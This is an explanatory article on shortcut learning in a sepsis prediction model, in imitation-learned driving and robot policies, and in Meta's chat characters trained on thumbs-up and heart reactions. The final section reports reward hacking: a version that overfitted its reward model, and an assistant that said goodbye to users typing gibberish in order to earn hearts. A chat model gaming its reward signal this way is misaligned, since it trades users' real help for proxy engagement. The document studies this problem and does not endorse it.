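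A simplified example shows how clinicians' actions can produce such a drop. Suppose a model's only input is whether a doctor has ordered a blood culture. Doctors have ordered one for 80 of 100 patients who are about to meet the criteria for sepsis, and for 10 of 100 who aren't. If we pick one patient at random from each group, the model ranks the two correctly 72% of the time (0.8 × 0.9) and gives them the same score 26% of the time. Ties count half, so the AUROC is 0.72 + 0.13 = 0.85. If we score all 200 patients before anyone has ordered a culture, they all get the same score and the AUROC is 0.5, because the model's only information came from the doctors' decisions.

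The results for individual orders fit this explanation. Stopping at the blood culture alone reduced Epic's AUROC from 0.62 to 0.53, and doctors may order cultures when they strongly suspect sepsis. Stopping at intravenous fluids reduced it only to 0.61, but doctors ordered fluids in only 29% of the sepsis cases, and typically a few minutes after the patient met the criteria.

However, an earlier cut-off leaves any model with less data. A typical patient with sepsis had 22 laboratory and medication orders on record at the first sign of treatment, compared with 79 when they met the criteria. The illness itself may also be harder to detect earlier.

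To separate these effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used only vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and information from past visits, with no clinicians' orders. With the earlier cut-off, its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell by 0.15. If the earlier cut-off alone would lower Epic's score by as much as it lowered the simple model's, about three fifths of Epic's drop had nothing to do with orders. This is only a rough estimate, because the models differ in other ways and a nurse's score may also reflect suspicion. When the researchers compared patients with similar amounts of data, Epic's model still did worse before treatment than before patients met the criteria, although the gap narrowed as the amount of data increased.

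The scoring method may also have lowered these figures. Each stay received the highest score the model gave it before the cut-off. Patients with sepsis met the criteria after a median of 5 hours, but stays without sepsis lasted a median of 86 hours and had no onset to end the scoring. Longer stays give a model more chances to produce a high score, which might help explain an AUROC below 0.5. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) notes that many studies score whole patients, and that most lack a comprehensive approach to validation.

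The study is therefore strong evidence that the model gave doctors at Michigan little early warning, but weaker evidence of how much it relied on their actions. The first finding matters more to a hospital deciding whether to use the model. Doctors learn nothing new from an alert that arrives after they have ordered antibiotics, and staff who often get such alerts learn to ignore the rest. Any reliance on clinicians' orders would also be risky if doctors came to trust the model enough to wait for an alert before ordering a culture, because the model would then lose the input that triggered its alerts.

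### Poor transfer between hospitals

A model can also fail at a new hospital because the patients are different, even if it doesn't use clinicians' actions. The 2021 study can't separate these two problems. Epic had developed its model at three other health systems, so the change of hospital could explain some of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's.

The definition of sepsis could also explain some of it. A researcher quoted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* objected that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise, though he did not call the company's analysis wrong. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute describes the developer's definition as based on sepsis-related treatment and care. If so, treatment helped both to define the outcome and to predict it, which makes a high score less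 surprising.

The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a later comparison of nine hospitals, covering more than 800,000 patient encounters between 2020 and 2022. The model's performance varied between hospitals. Differences in how ill the patients were, or how common sepsis was, could cause this even if the model used only vital signs.

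Kamran and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by applying different cut-offs to the same model at the same hospital. Poor transfer may explain why the AUROC was only 0.62 to begin with, but not why it fell to 0.47.

The two problems also need different remedies. Training a model on a hospital's own records should make it fit that hospital's patients better. But it may also teach the model when that hospital's doctors order cultures, making it more dependent on those doctors' decisions. Good results after local training therefore do not prove that a model can warn doctors early.

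### Epic's reply and the second version

In response to the 2024 study, an Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that several organisations had studied the same model with different clinical workflows and had published evidence of benefits to patients. Epic was arguing that the Michigan figures measure the wrong thing, not that they are incorrect. The argument has some merit, because even a late alert could help if it prompts a nurse to give antibiotics that a doctor has ordered.

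However, *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) found only one study suggesting that Epic's model improved outcomes. In that study, the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44% lower after a hospital introduced the alerts. But the study identified cases by billing codes, and closer attention to sepsis may have led staff to record milder cases as sepsis, which would lower the death rate without preventing any deaths. Kamran and colleagues cite another study in which the model did not speed up antibiotic treatment.

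Epic released a second version of the model in 2022, which the trade publication EHRIntelligence describes as a response to critical evaluations. The new version combines many small decision trees, and hospitals train it on their own records. Its inputs still include procedures and medication, but only Epic's customers can see the full specification. In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organisations still used the original.

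In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), Wong, Currey and colleagues tested the new version on 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems. Dutta and colleagues tested it on 198,494 encounters at a fifth, Mass General Brigham. Like the 2024 study, both studies also stopped the count at clinicians' first orders.

| Study | Model | Health system | AUROC up to onset of sepsis | AUROC up to clinicians' orders |
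|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kamran and colleagues | Version 1 | Michigan | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Kamran and colleagues | Simple model without orders | Michigan | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Wong, Currey and colleagues | Version 2 | Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Wong, Currey and colleagues | Version 2 | Oregon | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Wong, Currey and colleagues | Version 2 | Emory (Georgia) | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Wong, Currey and colleagues | Version 2 | MetroHealth (Ohio) | 0.92 | 0.90 |
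| Dutta and colleagues | Version 2 | Mass General Brigham | 0.89 | 0.75 (lactate test only) |

In the four-system study, the AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03. When the model correctly flagged a patient before clinicians acted, the median lead time was 1.4 to 7.1 hours, depending on the health system. This is good evidence that version 2 doesn't depend on clinicians' orders the way version 1 seemed to.

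However, the improvement from 0.47 to 0.80 at Michigan overstates the progress. The 2024 study covered only patients admitted to hospital, whereas the later studies included everyone who came to the emergency department. Many of those people go home the same day and are easy to tell apart from patients with sepsis. The studies also defined sepsis differently. When Wong, Currey and colleagues ran both versions on the same patients, version 1 scored between 0.65 and 0.84 up to the onset of sepsis. Version 2 was better at every site, but by less than a comparison across studies suggests.

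The result from Mass General Brigham is harder to interpret. Stopping at the first blood culture or antibiotic order did not lower the AUROC for the sepsis definition the model was trained on. Stopping at the first lactate order lowered it from 0.89 to 0.75, yet Dutta and colleagues write in their discussion that they found no significant degradation.

A change in the mix of patients may account for the drop. A second measure, which is higher when fewer of a model's high scores are false alarms, rose from 0.24 to 0.38. That rise would be odd if the model had simply become worse, but it makes sense if the remaining patients were sicker and more of them had sepsis. Among patients whom the emergency department admitted to hospital, the AUROC was also 0.75, even without an earlier cut-off. So the drop could mean that the model relies on lactate orders, or only that it distinguishes poorly between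 patients who are all fairly ill.

Version 2 still produces many false alarms. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, staff at the four health systems would have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case that began within the next 12 hours.

### When clinicians also define the outcome

Both studies of version 2 used the Sepsis-3 definition, which requires signs of organ failure around the time of a suspected infection. Researchers can't measure suspicion directly, so they infer it from an order for a culture together with antibiotics. Clinicians' actions are therefore part of the outcome the model predicts, whatever its inputs.

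An alert can then prompt the orders that make it count as correct. If the model flags a patient with failing kidneys but no infection, a cautious doctor may order a culture and a course of antibiotics, and the patient may then be counted as a sepsis case and the alert as a success. This could have happened at the four health systems, where version 2 was already sending alerts. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge the risk but note that sepsis rates stayed at their earlier levels, and that the hospitals had previously used alerts from version 1. At Mass General Brigham, clinicians never saw the model's scores, so the model could not have influenced their orders.

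Silent testing doesn't solve the opposite problem. If a patient has sepsis but nobody orders a culture or antibiotics, the record labels her as not having sepsis. A model's correct flag then counts as a false alarm, even though hospitals most want to catch cases like hers. Counting only the predictions made before treatment doesn't help either, because it changes the scoring only for patients whom doctors eventually treated.

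The recorded time of onset may also be too late to serve as a target. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read accounts of eight real sepsis cases. On average, they recommended starting antibiotics 7 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. Someone reading a case in a survey may suspect sepsis sooner than a busy doctor on a ward. Even so, a model could predict the recorded onset several hours ahead and still alert doctors later than they would want to act.

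## Driving and robot control: copying the last action

A sepsis model can learn to detect that a doctor already suspects sepsis from the tests she orders. A driving model can make a similar mistake, predicting that a driver will brake from signs that he is already braking. This happens in imitation learning, where engineers train a model, called a policy, to reproduce a person's actions. The policy receives camera images and other sensor readings and returns an action, such as braking or turning the wheel. In behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, the policy learns from logged pairs of observations and actions to predict the action from the observation.

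The model predicts the driver's action, and once it controls the car, its prediction becomes the car's next action. That action changes what the cameras record a moment later, so a mistake can compound within seconds, without any retraining.

### A brake light on the dashboard

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard illustration. Two identical networks learn from the same drives. One gets images of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other gets the same images with the dashboard masked. Both predict the driver's actions well, but only the second drives well. The first has learned to brake when the light is on, and since the light comes on only when the car brakes, it doesn't brake for a pedestrian. Treating an effect of braking as a reason to brake in this way is called causal confusion.

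Suppose the driver brakes 10% of the time, usually for several seconds at a stretch. When the light is on, he is still braking a moment later in 98% of cases, so P(brake | light on) is 98%. If an engineer switched the light on at random moments and the driver ignored it, the driver would still brake only 10% of the time, so P(brake | do(light on)) would be 10%.

De Haan and colleagues tested the idea on five simulated tasks: driving a weak car up a hill (MountainCar), making a one-legged robot hop (Hopper), and playing three Atari games. The demonstrations came from programs that had already mastered the tasks. In one version, the policy also received the expert's previous action, either as an extra number or as a symbol on the screen. This policy needed many more demonstrations to do as well as the one without the previous action, or never caught up. In Pong, it predicted the expert's actions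 better on held-out demonstrations but played worse.

Wang and colleagues used the video game *Grand Theft Auto V* to compare driving policies with and without a record of the car's recent path.

| | With recent path | Without recent path |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out driving | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance (higher is better) | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

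The policy with more information predicted better but drove worse. The collision counts are weak evidence on their own because their spread was almost as large as their averages, but this policy did worse on all three driving measures.

### Choosing the causes by experiment

A log may not contain enough information to identify the causes. In MountainCar, de Haan and colleagues measured how much each input revealed about the expert's next action. The two real causes gave 0.38 and 0.71 bits of information, and the previous action, which was not a cause, gave 0.65. A common statistical test checks whether an input still helps predict the next action once the previous state and action are known. All three figures then fell below 0.03 bits, because the car's present state follows almost exactly from its previous state and action, so none of the inputs would have appeared to matter.

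Their remedy has two stages. The first trains a policy for every possible set of causes. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ sets, so three inputs give 8 and thirty give more than a billion. One network can cover them all:

π_G(X) = f(X ⊙ G, G).

X is the list of inputs, and G is a list of ones and zeros that marks which inputs count as causes. ⊙ multiplies the two lists item by item, which sets the excluded inputs to zero. G changes at random during training, so the network learns to act on whatever inputs it receives.

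In the second stage, the researchers intervene by running the policy with different choices of G. They record the total reward of each run and estimate how much each input adds to it. They then try promising choices more often and keep the best. In the dashboard example, versions that use the brake light would crash more, so the light would get a low weight. Alternatively, the researchers can ask an expert what to do in the situations where the versions disagree most.

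On MountainCar and Hopper, tens of trial runs were enough to find the true causes. GAIL, another method that learns by acting in the simulator, needed about 1,500 runs on Hopper. DAgger, a widely used method that asks an expert to label the situations the policy encounters, needed hundreds of queries on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to reach similar rewards.

The Atari games were harder because the inputs were images. The researchers first compressed each image into 30 or 50 numbers, each ideally describing a separate thing, such as the ball or the paddle. If one number mixes a cause with a distraction, no choice of G can separate them. Trial runs then removed the harm from the symbol in two of the three games and reduced it in the third, but asking the expert didn't help.

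The remedy also has to run many bad policies to find a good one, which is acceptable in a game but not on a public road. De Haan and colleagues acknowledge that they tested it only in simpler, synthetic settings.

### The copycat problem

Even without a dashboard light, a policy can infer what the driver just did from two consecutive video frames, which show whether the car is slowing down. In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) describe what they call the copycat problem, in which a policy learns to recover the expert's previous action and repeat it. They expect this to happen when actions rarely change and recent observations reveal the last action.

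Suppose a 100-step log records a driver who waits at a red light for 40 steps, accelerates for 40 after it turns green, then brakes for 20 because a pedestrian steps out. From the second step onwards, a policy that copies the last action is right 97 times out of 99, or 98% of the time. Its two errors come when the light turns green and when the pedestrian appears. If this policy takes over at the red light, it will never set off, and if it takes over while the car is accelerating, it will never brake. A policy that bases its actions on the road scene but gets 5% of the steps wrong would score lower, at 95%, but it could respond to the light and the pedestrian. Low error on held-out drives is therefore weak evidence that a policy can drive.

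The car's speed can also reveal the last action. Most logged moments at zero speed occur during a wait, so zero speed predicts no acceleration. Hiding the previous action won't help if the policy still receives the speed. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2019 driving study by Codevilla and colleagues that noted a correlation between speed and desired acceleration. Speed is harder to discard than a brake light because a driver needs it to judge stopping distances.

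Wen and colleagues looked for copying in six simulated robots. They trained a small network to predict each policy's next action from its previous nine actions alone. The cloned policies were easier to predict than the experts in all six cases. In Hopper, the average squared error was 0.0011 for the clone and 0.0086 for the expert. The more predictable a clone was compared with its expert, the less reward it tended to earn. Some clones of a running robot never started to move.

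Showing the policy only one frame would hide the last action, but also the speed of everything in view. In these experiments, policies with two frames did better than policies with one in five of the six tasks, despite the copying. Wen and colleagues therefore kept both frames and tried to remove only the unwanted information. The policy first turns the frames into an internal summary e. A second network, the adversary, tries to work out the previous action from e and the correct next action. The policy learns to make this difficult, in effect by increasing

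H(previous action | e, next action),

where H measures the uncertainty that remains. The adversary already knows the next action, so the policy gains nothing by hiding information that the two actions share. Hiding everything about the previous action would also remove much of what the policy needs to predict the next one. A further penalty discourages any unnecessary detail in the summary.

| Simulated task | Cloning with two frames | With adversary and penalty | Expert |
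|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,750 | 2,150 | 2,348 |
| HalfCheetah | 820 | 1,250 | 1,336 |
| Walker2d | 592 | 1,296 | 2,428 |
| Hopper | 293 | 1,086 | 1,780 |
| Humanoid | 565 | 671 | 4,963 |
| Reacher | −64 | −54 | −10 |

Rewards rose in every task, though Humanoid's reward remained far below its expert's. In Hopper, using the adversary alone increased the policy's error in predicting the expert's next action about tenfold, yet more than doubled its reward, from 293 to 683. The robots' inputs were lists of joint positions. With camera images, the improvement was not yet significant, which matters for driving models that use cameras.

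### A causal error or an unfamiliar situation?

Spencer and colleagues dispute that these failures are causal errors. They blame covariate shift, a change in the mix of situations between training and deployment. The log records a good driver, so it mostly contains situations that good driving produces. If a policy brakes by mistake, it enters a situation that is rare in the log, where it is more likely to make another mistake. A feature that reveals the last action makes this worse, because each error then becomes an input to the next decision.

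Let T be the number of steps and ε the share of logged situations in which the policy errs. If mistakes didn't affect later steps, a policy with an ε of 1% would make Tε = 1 mistake in 100 steps. If one mistake can lead to others, the worst-case bound is T²ε = 100 mistakes, or one at every step.

Their main objection concerns the word "confounder". In the account by de Haan and colleagues, the previous situation and action are a confounder because they influence both what the policy sees now and what the expert does now. Spencer and colleagues reply that these experiments hid nothing relevant from the policy. As in the shop, where the advert's apparent effect disappears once a model knows who is keen, the observed and interventional probabilities then agree:

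P(action | situation) = P(action | do(situation)).

With unlimited data covering every combination, a flexible enough policy would learn that the brake light doesn't matter. The data would include moments when the light was on but the road was clear, and the driver released the pedal. On this view, the policy relies on the light because such moments are rare in the log or because the network is too limited to fit them.

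A true hidden confounder would cause a different problem, one that more drives of the same kind won't correct. Suppose a driver brakes because he hears a siren, but the car records no sound. In the log, a car that has begun to slow on an empty road will probably keep slowing, because its driver can hear a siren. A policy that learns this pattern will keep braking after slowing by mistake, even when there is no siren. The pattern will still appear in new drives, because slowing really is a sign of a siren when a person is driving.

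More data can therefore help engineers tell the two diagnoses apart. If they keep adding demonstrations, include the rare combinations and use a more flexible network, they should eliminate a problem caused by limited data or a limited model, but one caused by a hidden confounder should remain until they record the missing variable or intervene.

The evidence supports Spencer and colleagues' view of the original experiments. Some of the policies that saw the previous action did catch up with more demonstrations. Spencer and colleagues also report that cloning gave reasonable results in repeats of experiments where it had done badly, once the training was better and the networks were different. On standard simulated tasks, plain cloning from 25 demonstrations scored 3,258 on Hopper against the expert's 3,554, and 5,349 on Walker2d against 5,496.

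However, those policies received the full state of the robot. Wen and colleagues withheld velocities and external forces from theirs, and cloning then fell far short of the expert on the same two robots. The experts were different, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but the gap between cloning and the expert was much larger in Wen and colleagues' tests. A force that the expert can sense and the policy can't may influence both the last action and the next one, which makes it a hidden confounder. Spencer and colleagues accept that a hidden confounder would cause poor performance even with unlimited data. Real cars are probably closer to this case, since no log records everything a driver hears, knows or expects.

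The remedy depends on the diagnosis. Spencer and colleagues propose running the policy in a simulator to see which situations it gets into, then giving more weight to the logged examples that resemble them. This is similar to weighting clicks by propensities, and it needs no more help from the expert. It works only if the expert visited each of those situations at least sometimes. A log of careful driving may contain no examples of steering back from the edge of the road, and reweighting can't create them. In such cases someone has to show the policy what to do, as in DAgger. The proposal rests mainly on proofs, because plain cloning already did too well on the standard benchmarks for an improvement to show.

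### Recording what the person attended to

Engineers can also collect better evidence about the person's reasons in the first place. Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, recorded where people looked while they played 15 Atari games and drove in the CARLA simulator. They turned each gaze record into a map that is bright where the person was looking, including shortly before and after the frame in question. Training then minimises

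error in predicting the action + λ · mismatch with the gaze map,

where λ sets how much the gaze counts. The second term encourages the network to respond to the parts of the image that the person looked at. The finished policy doesn't need an eye tracker.

In the ordinary games, the gaze method raised scores by an average of 13.0% over plain cloning, and the best rival method without gaze data did equally well. In versions that displayed the previous action on the screen, the gain was 27.1%, against 17.9% for the best rival. The gaze method didn't fully undo the harm from displaying the previous action. In 11 of the 15 games, it scored lower with the action on screen than plain cloning did without it.

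In simulated driving, the method improved on cloning by 8.2% on familiar routes and 8.5% on routes with new combinations of weather and light. The test used only one trained model per method, so it doesn't show how much the results would vary between training runs. The larger figures in the paper's abstract, 179% for Atari and 76% for driving, compare the method's gain over cloning with the gains of other methods and are not increases in score.

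Gaze data can help a policy learn to ignore a light on the dashboard, but not the speed of the car ahead, because the driver is watching that car closely. Banayeeanzade and colleagues say their method is not designed for the copycat problem. They also acknowledge that people sometimes look at things that don't affect their decisions.

A person teaching a robot arm can state her reasons more directly. *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot learning to pick up a coffee cup that always stands next to a bowl. If the cup is always 10 cm to the right of the bowl, "go to the cup" and "go 10 cm to the right of the bowl" fit every demonstration equally well, and so does any average of the two. If someone later moves the bowl 30 cm to the left but leaves the cup in place, a policy that weights the two rules equally will miss the cup by 15 cm. Relevance is hard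 to separate from position for the same reason when search results never move.

In CIVIL, the teacher sticks small printed markers on the objects that matter and describes what she is doing, for instance "pick up the cup". Software blacks out everything else in the images, and the policy learns from what remains. A second network then learns to extract the same information from complete images, so the robot can later work without markers or speech.

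In one simulated task, the robot had to pick up a red block, which the demonstrations placed at either side of the table but never in the middle. After 120 demonstrations, CIVIL almost always picked it up from the middle, whereas other methods succeeded less than 20% of the time. On a real robot arm, Dai and colleagues paired target objects with distractions during training, such as a red button with a yellow cup behind it, and broke the pairing in the tests. CIVIL did better than two rivals on all four tasks. But part of its lead over one of them arose because that rival had to locate objects while the robot was moving and often failed to detect them near the gripper.

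Dai and colleagues also asked ten people to teach the real arm to put a cup under a coffee machine. Each person had five minutes with markers and speech, enough for about 9 demonstrations on average, and five minutes without, enough for about 11. Policies trained on about seven minutes of pooled data succeeded in over 77% of tests with CIVIL and about 40% with plain cloning. The test had only nine arrangements of objects, which each method tried after each of three training runs, and eight of the ten teachers had used robots before. The other objects were placed at random, so no spurious link was deliberately built into the demonstrations. Such links can still arise by chance in so few examples, but part of the gain may come from giving the robot less to learn.

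### Robots that follow the camera instead of the instruction

Markers are practical for a few demonstrations, but general-purpose robot policies learn from far larger logs. Many of these policies are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Open X-Embodiment, a common source of training data, contains over a million recorded episodes, collected separately in different places with different robots.

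Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, used a simulator to test three policies trained on this collection. When told to "put the spoon on the towel", an instruction from one part of the collection, all three consistently picked up a Coke can, a task that occurred only in another part. The researchers then trained π₀, another general-purpose policy, on real recordings that paired one camera position with one instruction and a second position with a second instruction. When they gave the second instruction from the first camera position, the robot carried out the first instruction, because it had learned to choose the task by camera position.

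The cause is the way the collection came together. If every laboratory has its own room, camera position and tasks, the look of the room reveals which task comes next, and the policy can ignore the words. For two equally large sets of recordings that share no camera positions and no tasks, Xing and colleagues express the strength of the link as

4 / (C + 4),

where C adds up the variety of tasks and camera positions within each set, in bits. If each set has one task and one camera position, C is 0 and the link is 1, the maximum. With two equally common tasks and two equally common positions in each set, C is 4 and the link is 0.5. With four of each, it is one third.

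More variety weakens the link in this measure but doesn't remove it, because the camera position still indicates which set a recording belongs to. The link falls to zero if the sets overlap fully, with both laboratories recording the same mix of tasks from the same mix of positions. The formula assumes that tasks and camera positions are unrelated within each set, which is more plausible for planned demonstrations than for ordinary driving. Xing and colleagues also found that recordings from different sources differed more in appearance than in the wording of their instructions. They suggest that this makes the visual shortcut easier to learn. Hermann and colleagues similarly found that networks favour features that are easy to extract.

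Collecting more data therefore helps only if it adds the right kind of variation, as *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) also argues. Where new recordings are impractical, existing ones can be altered. Xing and colleagues report that carefully chosen alterations reduced the problem both in simulation and on a real robot. Another option is to remove an input that encourages shortcuts, but *When Listening Becomes Easier* warns that other tasks may need it. One method it describes, AC-VLA, instead hides the wrist camera's images only while the gripper is closed.

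## Meta's chat characters: what thumbs-up and continued chats predict

A chat model can learn from how people react to its replies, such as whether they tap a thumbs-up or send another message. Meta logs these reactions in conversations with its AI characters, which users create and share on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the language model behind these characters, seven from before the public launch in July 2024 and eight from after it.

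Meta's stated goal is engagement, which it measures in two ways. Breadth is the average share of the test period (in days, for example) during which users were active. Depth is the average amount of activity, such as messages sent, among users who were active at all. Meta can measure both only once people are using a version, so it relies on reward models during training.

The main one is a preference model. Annotators read a conversation and choose the more engaging of two possible next replies, and the model learns to predict their choice:

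P(annotators prefer reply A to reply B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)).

Here x is the character's description and the conversation so far, r is the score, and σ is the sigmoid function from the search example.

User-signal models learn from production logs. Each takes a conversation and a single reply, and predicts whether the user reacted in a particular way. Meta tried five reactions, including love emojis and written complaints, and kept two: a thumbs-up, and another message from the user within ten minutes.

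A reply's score can be written as a(x) + b(x, y), where a(x) depends only on the conversation and b(x, y) on how well reply y suits it. When annotators compare two replies to the same conversation, a(x) cancels out, so learning it does not reduce the preference model's error. The logs record reactions to single replies in different conversations, so a user-signal model can reduce its error by learning a(x), even if it learns little about the replies.

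### Four biases in users' reactions

Nie and colleagues report four biases that make user-signal models unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce high-scoring replies more often. They give no numbers for any of these biases.

Users often skip the thumbs-up on a clarifying question and save it for the final answer. Suppose someone asks for help with a birthday party and the character asks how old the child is. The user types "six" and gives a thumbs-up only when the plan arrives. The question made the plan better, but the log records a thumbs-up only for the plan, so the model learns to prefer giving long answers over asking questions.

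Users also give more thumbs-up at the end of conversations, when characters often thank them or wish them good night. The model can then attribute the thumbs-up to these pleasantries. Nie and colleagues compare this problem to ChatGPT's flattery.

The ratio of positive to negative reactions differs between types of conversation, such as romantic role-play and requests for images. A model can therefore predict reactions by recognising the type of conversation instead of judging the reply.

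Finally, satisfaction carries over from earlier turns. Someone who has enjoyed ten replies may give the eleventh a thumbs-up even if it is mediocre, and the model can use earlier messages such as "haha, brilliant" to predict that rating. If cheerful users also get cheerful replies from the character, their mood confounds the relationship between cheerful replies and thumbs-ups.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives numbers for similar biases in Meta AI, the company's general assistant. Users left a heart on about 0.1% of its replies, often to close a conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get one. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts. They used it, alongside reward models for helpfulness and safety, to train two new versions of the assistant, which they tested on randomly assigned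 users.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts per reply | Replies containing "bye" | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% | 1.53 |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | 1.46 |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | 1.28 |

Both new versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. The version with the higher weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user typing gibberish.

The goodbyes can't explain most of the extra hearts. The higher weight added "bye" to about 2% of replies, so even if each of those became twice as likely to get a heart, the total would rise by only about 2%. The replies also became more cheerful, which probably mattered more. Conversations may also have become shorter, which would raise the number of hearts per reply even if users left the same number per conversation.

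Saying goodbye mid-conversation is a shortcut because it imitates the moment when people tend to leave hearts. Cheerfulness, by contrast, may actually cause people to leave hearts, in which case any fault lies in using hearts as the target. The loss of helpfulness was moderate. Under the preference formula, the gap of 0.25 between the first and last scores means annotators would choose the original assistant's reply about 56% of the time.

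### Predicting a reaction from the type of conversation

A model can score well without judging replies at all, as this invented example shows. Suppose a log contains 1,000 replies from romantic role-play and 1,000 from image requests, and half the replies in each group are good. The table shows how many got a thumbs-up.

| | Good replies | Poor replies | All replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romantic role-play | 425 of 500 (85%) | 375 of 500 (75%) | 800 of 1,000 (80%) |
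| Image requests | 125 of 500 (25%) | 75 of 500 (15%) | 200 of 1,000 (20%) |

A model that recognises only the type of conversation predicts 80% for every role-play reply and 20% for every image reply. It ranks a reply with a thumbs-up above one without in 64% of pairs and ties in 32%, so its AUROC is 0.80, counting each tie as half. A model that recognises only good replies has an AUROC of 0.55, and one that recognises both has 0.825. Learning to recognise good replies therefore adds only 0.025 to the AUROC of a model that already recognises the type.

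The type-only model can't choose between two replies to the same message, because it gives them the same score. It becomes harmful if it infers the type from the reply itself. If affectionate wording is a sign of role-play in the log, an affectionate reply to an image request will score higher than a plain one, and training will make the characters affectionate in conversations where nobody asked for it.

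A conversation's type can also determine whether it enters the training data. Meta generates several replies to a logged conversation, scores them, and keeps the best one only if it passes a threshold. At a 50% threshold, the type-only model would keep every role-play conversation and discard every image request. Meta limits such imbalances by controlling the mix of conversations beforehand, for instance by capping any one character at 3% of the sample.

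Because a(x) cancels out in training, nothing keeps the preference model's scores comparable between conversations. Meta found this when it picked conversations with low average scores in order to find difficult ones. Long conversations got lower scores whatever their difficulty, so role-play and romance were over-represented fourfold. Meta now picks the conversations in which the scores of different replies vary most, a measure that a(x) doesn't affect.

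Han and colleagues tested whether learning from single replies is a problem in itself. They took a public dataset of paired replies, kept one reply from each pair at random, and labelled it good or bad according to the annotators' original choice. A model trained on these single replies was only 3% less accurate at choosing between two replies than one trained on pairs. This is reassuring about single replies, but the result doesn't extend to production logs. The random selection made every conversation equally likely to carry a good or a bad label, which removed the link between conversation and reaction that makes production logs misleading.

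### Version 12

The clearest failure in Meta's series came in November 2024. Before releasing a version, Meta calculates its win rate, which is how often a reward model rates the new version's reply above the old version's. It uses one reward model for users' conversations and another for internal test conversations. After release, it measures engagement in a seven-day A/B test.

| Version | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
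|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 52.2% | 49.7% | −0.38% | +3.5% |
| 9 | 53.6% | 59.4% | +1.73% | +1.4% |
| 10 | 63.7% | 65.8% | +2.09% | +3.8% |
| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.47% | +18.2% |
| 12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.12% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| 15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.41% | +5.0% |

Version 12 had the highest win rate on user traffic and the worst result for depth. The damage was small, with a 95% confidence interval for depth from −5.6% to −0.2% and one for breadth that includes zero. But in the other seven versions, a higher win rate on user traffic mostly went with a larger gain in breadth, so Meta had good reason to expect version 12 to succeed.

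Nie and colleagues infer that training had overfitted to the reward model. On this account, version 12 learned to write replies that the reward model scored too highly because it had too little data on similar replies. This is plausible because they also found that preference models matched annotators' choices only 50–55% of the time, close to chance, on interactive conversations collected after the training data.

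No experiment isolates the feature that version 12 exploited. Nie and colleagues mention a sharp increase in emojis, but their appendix gives the share of replies with emojis as 20.2% for version 10, 15.9% for version 11 and 16.7% for version 12. They also cite version 12 as a reason for keeping user-signal models out of reinforcement learning, but don't explain what part those models played in training version 12.

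Results from other reward models did not clearly indicate a problem either. As a check, Meta uses a second preference model that takes both replies as input together, and it favoured version 12 in 66.8% of cases. In a small study, scores from the user-signal models generally rose from version 7 to version 12.

### Emojis that the reward model couldn't see

Bad habits can come from sources other than the reward model. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the text that the reward model read, so emojis couldn't affect a reply's score. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning.

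The paper attributes the rise to conversation history. A language model tends to continue in the style of the text before it, so a character whose earlier messages were full of emojis will probably use more in the next one. Driving policies that repeat the last action have a similar problem.

Other studies also find that chat models repeat habits from their earlier replies. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) reports that errors and quirks of style can spread from a model's earlier replies to its later ones. *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue* (Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined emotional-support conversations with older models such as GPT-4. A tactic such as giving advice reappeared in the model's next message 50–56% of the time, compared with 27% for human supporters. The large amount of advice the models gave overall doesn't fully explain this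 repetition, because they were much less likely to use a tactic if their previous message hadn't used it.

Imitation can explain why emojis appear in replies, but not by itself why they become more common during training, because Meta trains on fixed conversation histories in which the number of emojis doesn't grow. Training probably rewarded a trait that tends to occur with emojis, such as warmth or matching the mood of the conversation. As an invented example, if warm replies average 0.6 emojis and neutral ones 0.1, raising the share of warm replies from 20% to 76% raises the overall average from 0.2 to 0.48, even though the reward model's input contains no emojis.

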